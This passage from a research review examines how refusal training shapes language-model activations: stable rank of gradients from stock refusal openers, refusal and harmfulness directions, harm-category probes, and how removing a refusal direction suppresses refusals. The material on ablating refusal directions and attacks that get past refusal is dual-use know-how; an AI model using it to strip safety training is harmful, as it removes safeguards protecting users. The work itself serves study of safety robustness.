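Varied openers also have less effect at the start of training than the lemma suggests, because the model's existing predictions matter. Suppose a model is almost certain to open its reply to each of these requests with "Sure", and we train it on refusals with $m$ equally common openers. Every example then pushes $h$ away from the vector for "Sure". This shared push limits the stable rank of $P - E_r$, the matrix of predictions minus targets, to $2m/(m+1)$. With 16 openers, the limit is 1.88, while the targets alone have a stable rank of 16. Once the model has learned to spread its predictions evenly over the 16 openers, the stable rank rises to 15, but by then the pulls cancel out on average.

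### From the last layer to the middle

The refusal directions that control behaviour usually come from middle layers, so the argument has to carry the gradient backwards. Backpropagation does this by multiplying the gradient by each layer's Jacobian, a matrix that records how each number leaving the layer responds to each number entering it. Labunets proves that for any matrix $A$ and any invertible square matrix $B$,

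$$\frac{\mathrm{sr}(A)}{\kappa(B)^2} \;\le\; \mathrm{sr}(AB) \;\le\; \kappa(B)^2\,\mathrm{sr}(A),$$

where the condition number $\kappa(B)$ is the most that $B$ stretches any direction divided by the least. If $\kappa$ is 1, the layer stretches everything equally and the stable rank passes through unchanged.

This bound is of little use for real models. If each layer had a condition number of 2, the bound would allow the stable rank to change by a factor of 4 per layer, or 65,536 over eight layers. The stable rank of 80 gradients always lies between 1 and 80, so a bound this loose excludes nothing. The argument also requires one Jacobian to apply to every request, but a transformer's Jacobians depend on the prompt because its attention patterns do. Labunets acknowledges both problems and turns to measurement.

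Labunets measured gradients in OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct with its weights frozen. The measurements used 80 harmful requests that the model refuses with a reply starting with "I", paired with refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 phrases, each with a different first token. As the pool grew, the stable rank of the last-layer gradients rose and soon levelled off, as the calculation above predicts for a model that makes the same prediction every time. The stable rank in a middle layer was about 2.3 times as high, and this ratio stayed between 1.9 and 2.5 for all nine pool sizes. Variety at the output therefore reaches the layers where refusal is decided.

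Labunets also tested the shared-Jacobian assumption by fitting a single linear map from the last-layer gradients to the middle-layer gradients. On the examples used to fit it, the map's squared error was about 35% of the middle-layer gradients' squared size, so the assumption holds only roughly.

### Do training steps follow the refusal direction?

Training changes activations indirectly, by changing the weights, so the gradient with respect to an activation may not match the activation's actual change. To measure that change, Labunets took one very small training step on a single example, recorded how far the activation moved, and restored the original weights before the next example.

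He did this for seven sets of 60 harmful prompts with three kinds of target: the model's own refusals, the answers it gave when its refusals were suppressed, and random English words. In a middle layer, steps on refusals moved activations along the refusal direction, and steps on the other two targets moved them the opposite way. The main axis of the updates had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions in 2,048 dimensions. The axis therefore accounts for about 31% of the refusal direction's squared length, so the first token explains a substantial part of the direction but not most of it.

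The updates and the displacements of harmful activations from the harmless mean also had similar stable ranks, around 1 to 3. Most of their agreement came from one shared shift. When Labunets subtracted the means and compared the remaining directions of variation, the match was weaker, and in the middle layer the overlap depended more on the set of prompts than on whether the target was a refusal.

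These steps were taken on a finished model, so they provide only limited evidence about its training history. Because the refusal direction controls whether this model refuses, almost any step that makes refusal more likely should move activations along it, however the direction first arose.

The released checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B give some evidence about where the refusal direction comes from. The base model rarely refused, and removing its difference-in-means direction had almost no effect on behaviour. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of the 60 test prompts, and removing the direction reduced refusals. The direction therefore starts to control behaviour during supervised fine-tuning, which trains on written replies, as the theory predicts. But this stage also changes much else about the model, so the comparison does not show that repeated openers produce the direction.

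### Fine-tuning with varied openers

In one of two tests of the link to robustness, Labunets left the model unchanged and selected groups of 80 refused prompts. The refusals in the source dataset for each group had between 1 and 16 different first tokens. Groups with more first tokens had higher stable ranks, and removing the refusal direction reduced refusals slightly less in those groups. However, the groups contained different requests, and the model's own refusals were much less varied than those in the dataset. The prompts with more varied refusals in the dataset may themselves be more varied.

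The other experiment avoids this problem by keeping the prompts fixed. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions that the model would normally answer and trained separate copies of the model to refuse them with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 balanced openers. By the lemma, the stable ranks of the targets are 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3. The last two are lower than the number of openers because 40 refusals don't divide evenly by 12 or 16, so some openers are slightly more common. Labunets compared the copies, each at its first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions.

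Training with more openers raised the stable rank of the activations, most clearly in the middle and late layers, and made removing the refusal direction suppress fewer refusals. Labunets also tracked the effect of removing the direction throughout training for two of the copies. It lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points in the copy trained with 8 openers and by at most 37.5 points in the copy trained with 16.

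This is the best evidence that repeated openers make refusal easier to remove, since only the wording of the refusals differed. But removing the direction had the largest effect around when the refusal rate first peaked, and the effect shrank as training continued on the same refusals. A model's openers therefore don't determine on their own how vulnerable it is, and the gap between copies at one checkpoint may not last until the end of a long training run.

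The experiment also started from a model that could already refuse requests, so it shows how 40 new refusals build on an existing mechanism, which may differ from how the mechanism first forms. All of these results come from one small model, with English prompts. The robustness test removes a single direction, and Labunets leaves removing several for future work. He does not expect varied refusals alone to be a complete defence.

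*Refuse without Refusal* provides independent evidence, from a larger model, for one early step of the argument, that stock openers make the output more uniform. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on safety replies with and without a stock refusal statement before the explanation. When the training replies included the statement, the model's predictions for the first token of its reply to harmful prompts were more concentrated. The experiment did not measure the rank of the activations, so it does not show whether they occupy fewer dimensions.

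### A large shift or a tight cluster?

The stable ranks in these experiments are uncentred, so they depend partly on the size of the shift that all refused requests share. In the earlier example of a shifted cloud, the uncentred stable rank was 1.25. If the shift shrinks from 10 units to 5 and the scatter stays the same, the stable rank rises to 50/25.25, or 1.98.

A shorter shift could therefore explain a higher stable rank in the copies trained on varied openers, even if the requests are no more spread out. It could also explain why removing the refusal direction has less effect, because a model that refuses equally often with a shorter shift may depend less on that shift. Labunets matched the copies by refusal rate and not by the length of the shift, so the results can't distinguish a shorter shift from a wider spread of requests. Distinguishing them would require the length of the shift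 and the centred participation ratio for each copy.

The low stable ranks support the claim that repeated refusals give harmful requests a large common displacement, but they are not evidence of NC1.

### An earlier test with centred data

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) did centre their data in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, but they used a toy model. They trained transformers with about three million parameters on an artificial language in which every input combined a task with material to apply it to. Certain combinations counted as unsafe, just as "design" is harmless with "cycle" but not with "bomb". Safety training then taught the models to answer every unsafe input with one token, repeated for the whole reply.

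After preference training, the direction of greatest variance accounted for 62% of the variance in activations among unsafe inputs and 12% among safe ones, measured around each class's mean. These figures correspond to centred stable ranks of about 1.6 and 8.3. Results were similar for supervised training and for unlearning, which trains a model to make unwanted outputs less likely. In this toy model, then, unsafe inputs came to differ from one another mainly along one direction. A shift common to all unsafe inputs cannot explain this, because measuring around the class mean removes any such shift.

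But the cloud became concentrated mainly because its variance grew along that one direction, whereas under NC1 the variance would shrink in every direction. The growth may reflect how strongly each input triggers the refusal token, though Jain and colleagues did not test this. They also found that the distance between the safe and unsafe clusters grew relative to the scatter within them, which is a change toward NC1.

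The refusals in this experiment were more repetitive than those in any real dataset, and the experiment didn't include a version with varied refusals for comparison. Jain and colleagues also found separate clusters for safe and unsafe prompts in Llama-2 7B chat and Llama-3 8B chat, but the 62% figure comes only from the toy model.

They also examined the change in the weights, $\Delta W$, which, like any matrix, is a sum of rank-one edits that each respond to a single input direction. In the toy models, a few strong edits produced most of the effect. Unsafe inputs lay along the directions these edits respond to and safe inputs hardly did, so $\Delta W$ changed how the models processed unsafe inputs and barely affected safe ones. Much of its output was also in directions that the original weights barely used, which helps explain why separate clusters formed.

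When Jain and colleagues moved the supervised model's weights further along $\Delta W$ than training had, the model became more robust to attacks and still handled safe inputs well. This supports the view that $\Delta W$ carries the refusal behaviour. For Llama-2, they could only compare the chat model with the pretrained one, because Meta did not release the version between instruction training and safety training. The difference between those two models includes everything the chat model learned about following instructions.

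Later work on larger models seems to suggest the opposite. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compared released checkpoints and found that reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15%. The weight changes from reinforcement learning still had nearly full rank. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average of 99.8% of the maximum possible rank for the preference training of Tulu-3-8B.

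These results are compatible with a few directions accounting for most of the weight change. Ordinary rank counts every nonzero direction, however small. A matrix with one singular value of 100 and 999 of 0.1 has a rank of 1,000 but a stable rank of about 1.001. The released models also trained on much more than refusals during these stages, so we can learn little from their overall weight changes about the part that produces refusal. Whether a weight change concentrated in a few directions is easy to undo is a separate question.

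### Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

Labunets derives his results for supervised training only. Preference optimisation has a different gradient. As Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, set out, methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) depend on the difference between the log probabilities of a preferred and a rejected reply. For the first token, the term with the model's predictions cancels, and the pull on the last activation is proportional to

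$$w_{\text{preferred}} - w_{\text{rejected}} .$$

Preference optimisation can concentrate activations at least as strongly as supervised training. If every preferred reply opens with "I" and every rejected one with "Sure", all the pairs push activations along a single line. Varying the refusals alone would not help much, because every pair would still push away from "Sure", and the stable rank of the differences between targets would stay below 2. The rejected replies would need varied openers as well. If both replies in a pair open with the same token, that token contributes nothing to the training signal, which comes from later words.

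Training a model to prefer one of two similar replies can backfire. Razin and colleagues found that training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes", because the difference between two similar token vectors may point in a direction unrelated to either. In one experiment, preference training meant to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Filtering out the pairs with the most similar internal representations prevented the drop.

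The evidence that training acts mainly on the start of the reply is more consistent across methods. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that the gradients of both supervised training and DPO concentrate on the early tokens of the reply and leave later predictions close to the base model's. That result covers several tokens, though, while Labunets measures only the first.

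In the simplest forms of reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, and each token contributes the same gradient as in supervised training, multiplied by how much better or worse than expected the reply scored. The model therefore trains mostly on the openers it already prefers. If supervised training has left it with a single opener, it will rarely generate alternatives, and reinforcement learning will probably make that opener even more likely. This is an inference from the form of the gradient, and none of these papers tests it.

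The OLMo checkpoints partly fit this account. The refusal directions after preference training and reinforcement learning stayed closely aligned with the one from supervised training, and their stable ranks were similar. But removing the direction suppressed far more refusals at the later checkpoints than right after supervised training. Because this vulnerability rose without a matching fall in stable rank, the results are evidence against using stable rank as a general predictor of how easily refusal can be removed. Labunets treats the comparison as descriptive because the stages differ in data, length and method.

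Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: on plain supervised replies, on replies that reason about safety before deciding, and with ORPO, a form of preference optimisation. In all three models, the refusal directions from supervised training and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the distance between activations for harmful and harmless requests, relative to the size of the activations, peaked in the middle layers under supervised training and ORPO. With reasoning, it rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak.

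This suggests that the content of the reply affects the geometry more than the choice between supervised and preference training does. It also fits the idea that stock refusals concentrate the signal, since reasoning delays the refusal. But Nguyen and colleagues measured the length of the shift at each layer, not the number of dimensions it spans, and the ORPO runs used a different mix of prompts. Their results show that reasoning spreads the refusal signal over more layers, though the signal could still occupy a single direction in each layer.

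## Do different kinds of harmful request become indistinguishable to the model?

Refusal training moves a model's internal representations of harmful requests a long way in the same direction, but that shift alone would not make fraud, violence and privacy violation any less distinct from one another. The models studied so far do seem to represent these categories differently. But most studies compare harmful and harmless requests that also differ in wording and source, and few examine the same model before refusal training.

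### Fifty-five probes and one shared direction

The strongest evidence for merging comes from *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025), a study of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, and its weights form a vector pointing from one class towards the other. Shah and colleagues trained a probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They trained each probe on ten harmful prompts of that kind and ten harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

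They then stacked the 55 weight vectors and computed their effective rank, here the smallest number of directions needed to account for a chosen share of the vectors' total squared length, or energy. With a 95% share, the effective rank was one at every layer except the second-to-last. Qwen2-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern, though its main direction accounted for a smaller share of the energy.

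This calculation did not subtract the average probe vector first, so it falls into the centring trap. We can write each probe vector as the average $\bar w$ plus a private part $p_i$. The share of energy along the main direction is then at least

$$\frac{\|\bar w\|^2}{\|\bar w\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|p_i\|^2}.$$

The shared direction can hold 95% of the energy even if a typical private part is 23% as long as the average, and the private parts of 55 probes can span up to 54 dimensions. In the earlier example of eight categories with a shared part of length 10, shortening the private parts from 3 to 2.2 raises the shared direction's share to 95%, but the category means still lie 3.3 units apart. If requests scatter around their category mean by 0.5 in each direction, a rule that picks the nearer of two category means would misclassify fewer than one request in 2,000.

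The 95% figure therefore shows that the probe vectors mostly point the same way. The model may still distinguish fraud from violence, because the experiment didn't test whether a probe could tell the two apart.

Harmful and harmless prompts also differ along more than one direction. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%. The new probes again shared a direction, which carried at least 84% of their energy at every layer.

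They also tested whether the probe vectors group by type of harm, so that the probe for racial hate lies closer to the one for religious intolerance than to the one for investment scams. They clustered the vectors and compared the clusters with the dataset's 11 categories, using an index on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The average was 0.0003, and no layer exceeded 0.072. This could mean the model doesn't organise harms the way the dataset does. But ten prompts per kind of harm is a small sample, and the part of each vector unique to its kind may be mostly noise.

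The direction the probes share may reflect differences between datasets rather than harm. All of the probes contrasted harmful questions with Alpaca instructions, so the shared direction includes anything that distinguishes the two sets. For several probes, Shah and colleagues listed the highest-scoring words from a separate text collection. The lists for weapons at layer 16 and data theft at layer 19 share nine of their ten words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". When they combined the probes and tested them on harmful requests and maths problems from other datasets, accuracy averaged 65%.

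### Separating datasets instead of harms

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how much probes of this kind rely on style. They trained probes on the activations of seven Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but accuracy fell sharply on harmful requests from other datasets. One probe for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct classified only 0.4% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, as harmful.

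A much simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases, and used no language model, did nearly as well on the familiar datasets. It scored between 84% and 100%.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length. In three of the models, the probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the edited requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had learned the typical form of a harmful request, so they flagged most harmless requests written in that form.

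Wang and colleagues conclude that such probes capture shallow patterns instead of the meaning of harm. Their evidence supports this conclusion about the probes well, but we can infer less from it about the models. A probe uses whatever most easily separates its two training classes. If harmful requests always differ in style from harmless ones, the probe can rely on style even if the model has a better signal of harm.

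Differences in wording can produce near-perfect separation between prompts even in a network that has learned almost nothing. Maruyama and Pace tracked Olmo 3 7B through 39 checkpoints, from random initialisation to the finished chat model. They posted this exploratory work on the forum LessWrong, where it carries an automated rejection notice under a rule against AI-assisted writing, and there appears to be no paper version. For each of seven categories of harm, they took up to 1,000 prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and computed the difference between their mean activation at layer 15 and that of Alpaca prompts.

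Maruyama and Pace scored each direction by the chance that a random harmful prompt lies further along it than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance level. The scores were already about 0.9 at the earliest checkpoints. Even a network with random weights gives different words different vectors, so two datasets that favour different words will separate. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts, the early scores dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8.

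They also tested the directions on AdvBench and HarmBench, using Wang and colleagues' edited prompts as the harmless class so that harmful and harmless requests had the same structure. The untrained network scored only about 0.5 to 0.7, and the scores rose during training. This is better evidence that the model gradually learns something about harm itself.

With a trained network, the risk is that a direction scores well by accident. Maruyama and Pace shuffled the harmful and harmless labels 20 times and recomputed the direction each time. The average score was 0.51, about what chance would give, but single runs at late checkpoints could score very high or very low. One high score is therefore weak evidence without a control. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a common control, in which researchers train the probe on random labels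 for words to see how much it can memorise.

Several studies look for harmfulness at the last token of the request, which can also mislead. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that in 71 of 75 runs, which token came last explained where requests fell along the harm direction. A direction found this way could partly reflect how the requests end, such as with a question mark or a full stop.

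### What remains when the wording matches

*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* deals with most of these problems by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in nearly the same words. For example, it pairs a request about claiming someone else's tax refund with one about filing one's own return. In the published examples, both requests in a pair end in the same punctuation mark, which should limit the last-token problem.

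The experiment used 100 pairs for each of 11 categories in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one. The difference in means for each category is then a vector $v_c$ from which the topic has largely cancelled out. Pairs drawn from all categories give a general harm vector in the same way. If $\hat v_g$ is the general vector scaled to length 1, the part of a category's vector that it does not account for is

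$$\tilde v_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat v_g)\,\hat v_g .$$

If every category differed from harmless requests in exactly the same way, this residual would contain only noise. To find out what it contains, the researchers added each residual to the activations of harmless instructions and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm.

The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models, making the models judge harmless instructions as harmful. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects. The residuals for the other five categories, which include fraud and malware, had weak or near-zero effects. The models therefore seem to recognize fraud as harmful mainly through the general direction, while the residuals for hate speech and adult content also signal harm.

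The categories ranked in a very similar order across models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97. Random noise in each model's activations would not produce such agreement, but quirks of the prompts might, because the same kinds of pairs went into the vectors for all three models. A repeat with 100 new harmless instructions gave similar results, but it tested the same residuals, so it doesn't show that a new set of pairs would reproduce them.

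This is the best evidence that the categories stay distinct in models with refusal training, because neither topic nor sentence form can easily explain the result. But the experiment did not include the base models, so it cannot show whether refusal training brought the categories closer together. It also took the vectors from the end of the request rather than from the decision token, where the theory allows collapse and where Reblitz-Richardson found activations to be low-dimensional in general.

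### From particular harms to a general signal

The matched-pair experiment partly explains how specific and general harm signals may be connected. A residual is at right angles to the general harm vector at the layer where the experimenters add it, so it contributes nothing to the general signal there. But at later layers, most residuals moved the activations towards the general harm vector more than random directions did. Later layers apparently turn a specific sign of harm into a general one.

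*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) found a similar arrangement in a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper breaks the model's computation down into features, which are learned components that each tend to be active for one recognisable kind of text. It then estimates how strongly each feature influences the others.

The researchers started from a feature that was active for harmful requests in general and traced its inputs. Many of these were features for particular harms, such as backdoors in hacking. The features for particular harms were mostly active in ordinary text of the kind used for pretraining, while the general features were mostly active in conversations between a user and the assistant. The researchers suggest that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then combines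 these into a new concept of a harmful request, which triggers the refusal.

On this account, refusal training adds a shared signal that depends on the specific ones as inputs. Any part of the model that used only the general features would then treat fraud and violence alike, but the model as a whole would still represent the difference. The general signal also involves many features. Several dozen were consistently influential when the model refused a set of 200 harmful prompts, and they fell into several loose groups. This is consistent with *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which finds separate directions for different kinds of refusal.

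The evidence that fine-tuning creates the general features is more indirect. Anthropic reports that when it learned features from pretraining data alone, very few of them concerned refusal. But pretraining text contains few refusals by an assistant, so a method applied only to that text would probably miss refusal features even if the model had them. The connections between features are also estimates, and Anthropic presents the account as a hypothesis.

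Different kinds of harm also seem to become detectable at different layers. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measured the layer at which a harm signal first appears in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and in OLMo2-7B.

| Kind of harm | Average onset layer, Llama-8B | Average onset layer, OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Hate speech | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| Cyberattack | 11.3 | 10.2 |
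| Sexual content | 12.7 | 11.9 |
| Social stereotypes | 19.4 | 21.3 |

Among the harm categories, the signal for social stereotypes also rose least steadily from layer to layer, only slightly more steadily than for harmless prompts. The paper concludes that a single direction is not enough for such diffuse harms. The signal for violence may appear first because violent requests contain recognizable words, while a stereotype often depends on the meaning of a whole sentence. The layer where each signal first appears may therefore reflect wording as well as harm.

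### Before and after refusal training

The comparisons so far describe finished models, and measuring the base model too can change how we interpret them. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* trained probes to separate AdvBench requests from Alpaca instructions in versions of Llama-3-8B with safety training. The two sets were easy to distinguish in those models, but also in the base model, so the separation does not by itself show an effect of safety training. According to the paper, the probes may have relied on differences between the two datasets.

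Maruyama and Pace give the most detailed account of how these directions change during training, although their prompts have the same problem. They measured the angle between each category's direction in Olmo 3 7B and a general harm direction computed from all seven categories. These angles changed sharply within about the first thousand training steps, then stayed fairly stable for the rest of pretraining. Violence and non-violent crime remained close to the general direction, and privacy violation was consistently the furthest from it.

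The main exception came at supervised fine-tuning, when the directions for privacy violation and hate speech moved somewhat closer to the one for general harm. This would be expected if training on similar refusals made outlying categories more like the rest. But the change was modest, and the seven categories still had clearly different directions in the final model.

The angle could also shrink because the shared part grew, even if nothing was lost. In the eight-category example, doubling the shared part from 10 to 20 raises the cosine between a category's vector and the shared direction from 0.96 to 0.99, but the categories stay the same distance apart. Maruyama and Pace report that the lengths of the category vectors had largely settled long before fine-tuning. That makes it more likely that the private parts shrank somewhat, but Maruyama and Pace did not measure those parts separately.

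Some of the differences between categories probably reflect vocabulary, because the same broad pattern of angles between categories was already present at initialisation, before the model had learned what any word meant. The finding that categories never merge still accurately describes the activations, but it is weaker evidence that the model distinguishes kinds of harm, since a model that represented only words would also separate privacy questions from drug questions.

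Maruyama and Pace also measured scatter, the average squared distance of prompts from their category mean, which bears on NC1. Scatter among harmful prompts fell by orders of magnitude during early and middle pretraining. But it fell in almost the same way for harmless prompts, and most of the fall came long before the model learned to refuse. A researcher who compared only the first and last checkpoints could easily mistake this general contraction for an effect of refusal training. But the measurements come from a middle layer, so they don't rule out a collapse closer to the output.

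After pretraining, the effect of these directions on behaviour changed more clearly. Maruyama and Pace added directions from different checkpoints to the activations of the final model. Directions from late pretraining raised its refusal rate modestly, while those from after supervised fine-tuning raised it much more. This fits Anthropic's account, in which fine-tuning connects existing knowledge of harm to refusal. The later directions may also have had a larger effect partly because directions from a nearby checkpoint fit the final model better.

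*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) measures how tightly activations cluster within each of 14 BeaverTails categories at the last layer of Qwen3.5-9B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. The measure, von Mises–Fisher concentration, treats each activation as a direction from the origin and is higher when the directions lie closer to their average. If refusal training tightened the clusters, the concentration should be higher in the tuned model.

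The highest concentrations they report are in the base model, at 18,281 for violence and 17,779 for non-violent unethical behaviour. The highest in the tuned model is 15,633, for child abuse. This gap corresponds to a small difference in average cosine with the mean direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, for example, the average cosine is about 0.88 for a concentration of 15,633 and about 0.89 for 18,281.

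These figures show no sign of tightening, but they are a weak test of it. Each model's top values come from different categories, so they don't show how any one category changed. The measure is also uncentred, so a component shared by all activations would make every category look concentrated, and Uehara and colleagues give no value for harmless text for comparison.

They also trained a classifier for each category to separate harmful from harmless text with flat boundaries. Two boundaries worked best for 12 of the 14 categories in the tuned model and for 12 in the base model, so a simple boundary between harmful and harmless text does not come from refusal training. In the base model, the classifiers already averaged 95.6% accuracy at the fourth layer. At such an early layer, they probably rely heavily on wording.

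Twelve categories have results for both models. Recognition accuracy differed by at most one percentage point in seven of them and was 5 to 16 points higher in the tuned model in the other five, which include violence, self-harm and privacy violation. All five come from the end of the alphabetical list of categories, which suggests that the gap reflects a difference between experimental runs rather than between models. The base model's two highest concentrations are also in these five categories. With a cone-shaped boundary instead of a flat one, accuracy in the base model was at least 93% in every category, so the information needed to recognise the categories was present before tuning.

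Matched pairs show that three tuned models keep some kinds of harm distinct, so this finding doesn't depend on differences in wording or mismatched datasets. There is less evidence that refusal training left those distinctions intact, because only the Olmo and Qwen comparisons measured categories in a base model, and neither did so with matched prompts.

There is better evidence that training consolidates the production of harmful answers across categories. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that support harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks, and removed them by setting them to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models, removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even under attacks that normally get past refusal. Removing weights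 identified from malware requests alone also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The weights for different harms overlapped substantially with each other, but hardly at all with those for a factual quiz.

Orgad and colleagues ran the same test on base models. Reducing harmful answers by the same amount usually damaged these models' general ability more, so the weights for harmful answers were less separate from the rest. In the OLMo-3-7B checkpoints, a separation that did not depend on refusal appeared only once preference training began. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish the effect of alignment training from that of further training in general. But instruction tuning alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, showed no such separation once they disabled refusal.

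This sharing is in the weights that produce answers, and doesn't imply that the model can't tell the requests apart. After the removal, the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them.

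## Is the harmful content compressed, or only the decision to refuse?

Recognising that a request is harmful and deciding to refuse it are separate steps. A model can get one right and the other wrong, for example by refusing a harmless question or answering a request that it would call harmful if asked. The decision has only two outcomes, so a model could represent it in one dimension without losing information, but compressing the content of harmful requests that far would erase the differences between them. In the models studied so far, the content seems to stay varied while the decision occupies a narrow part of the activations, but it is unclear whether refusal training made it narrow.

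### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for the two steps in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the decision token.

At both the last token of the request and the decision token, the harmful requests that the model refused formed one cluster, and the harmless requests that it answered formed another. Harm and refusal coincide in these clusters, so separating them requires looking at the model's mistakes. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the harmless one. At the decision token, the harmful requests that it answered lay closer to the answered cluster, and the harmless requests that it refused lay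 closer to the refused one.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises an objection to its own result. The model may have misjudged these requests by the time it reached the decision token, in which case the activations there would still reflect the model's judgment of how harmful they were.

A causal test addresses this. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the decision token. The two had a cosine of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but adding either one to the activations of harmless requests made the models refuse, so refusal rates alone could not distinguish them. The researchers therefore asked the models whether each request could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues report these typical answers:

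| Request | No change | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The top row alone would be weak evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment intact, because the direction might just make "No" more likely. The bottom row suggests that it does. If adding the refusal direction made a request seem more harmful, the answer for harmful requests would stay at "Certainly". The two directions therefore do different things, but the refusal direction may represent something closer to a set of words than a decision to decline. A reader raised this point on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, and the researchers replied that "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does.

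When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test, adding a harmfulness direction flipped 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But in a rerun on Llama that used random directions of the same length as a control, the harmfulness direction flipped no answers. The causal evidence is therefore less certain for Llama 3.1 than for Qwen.

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions differ more between categories of harm than refusal directions do. We would expect this if the categories share a decision to refuse but differ in content. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation between harmfulness and refusal directions as a weakness and fine-tunes models to couple them.

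### What remains after one direction is gone

If harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, removing one should leave the other. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested this in 12 small models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. Each family included a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a version of the tuned model from which other people had removed the refusal direction.

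Llorente-Saguer read the activations in two ways. The content reading takes the highest value each number in the activation reaches at any token of the request. The other reading takes the activation at the decision token. In the four tuned models, the directions separating harmful from harmless requests under the two readings were about 73° apart, a cosine of about 0.3. Unrelated directions in models of this size would typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so the two directions are clearly different but not independent. Some of the angle may come from the method, since a list of highest values isn't an activation that occurs at any one position. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the directions are separate features or two views of the same one.

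Removing a direction gives stronger evidence. Llorente-Saguer scored each direction by its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request lies further along it than a random harmless one. Removing the decision-token direction lowered the AUROC at the decision token by 0.19 to 0.40, but changed the AUROC under the content reading by at most 0.02. The models whose refusal direction had been removed from the weights also matched the ordinary tuned models to within 0.003. Removing refusal from these models therefore left their harm signal almost unchanged.

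Another test measured how much harm signal remained in each reading after its own difference in means was removed. A new direction fitted to the remainder had a mean AUROC of 0.598 for the content reading and 0.780 at the decision token. The harm signal was therefore more concentrated in the content, which seems to contradict the idea that the content is varied and the decision is narrow.

But the test measures how harmful requests differ from harmless ones, not how harmful requests differ from one another. Removing the difference in means also gives the two sets of examples used for fitting the same average in every remaining direction, so the method itself causes part of the drop. Shah and colleagues removed probe directions instead, which does not equalise the averages, and their new probes were still about 87% accurate.

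Llorente-Saguer's work also shows that a measure of harmfulness taken at the end of a request can pick up other differences between the datasets. Every AdvBench prompt in the study ended with a punctuation mark, compared with 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts, and that difference alone separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before measuring anything, but the two sets still differ in vocabulary.

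### What post-training adds

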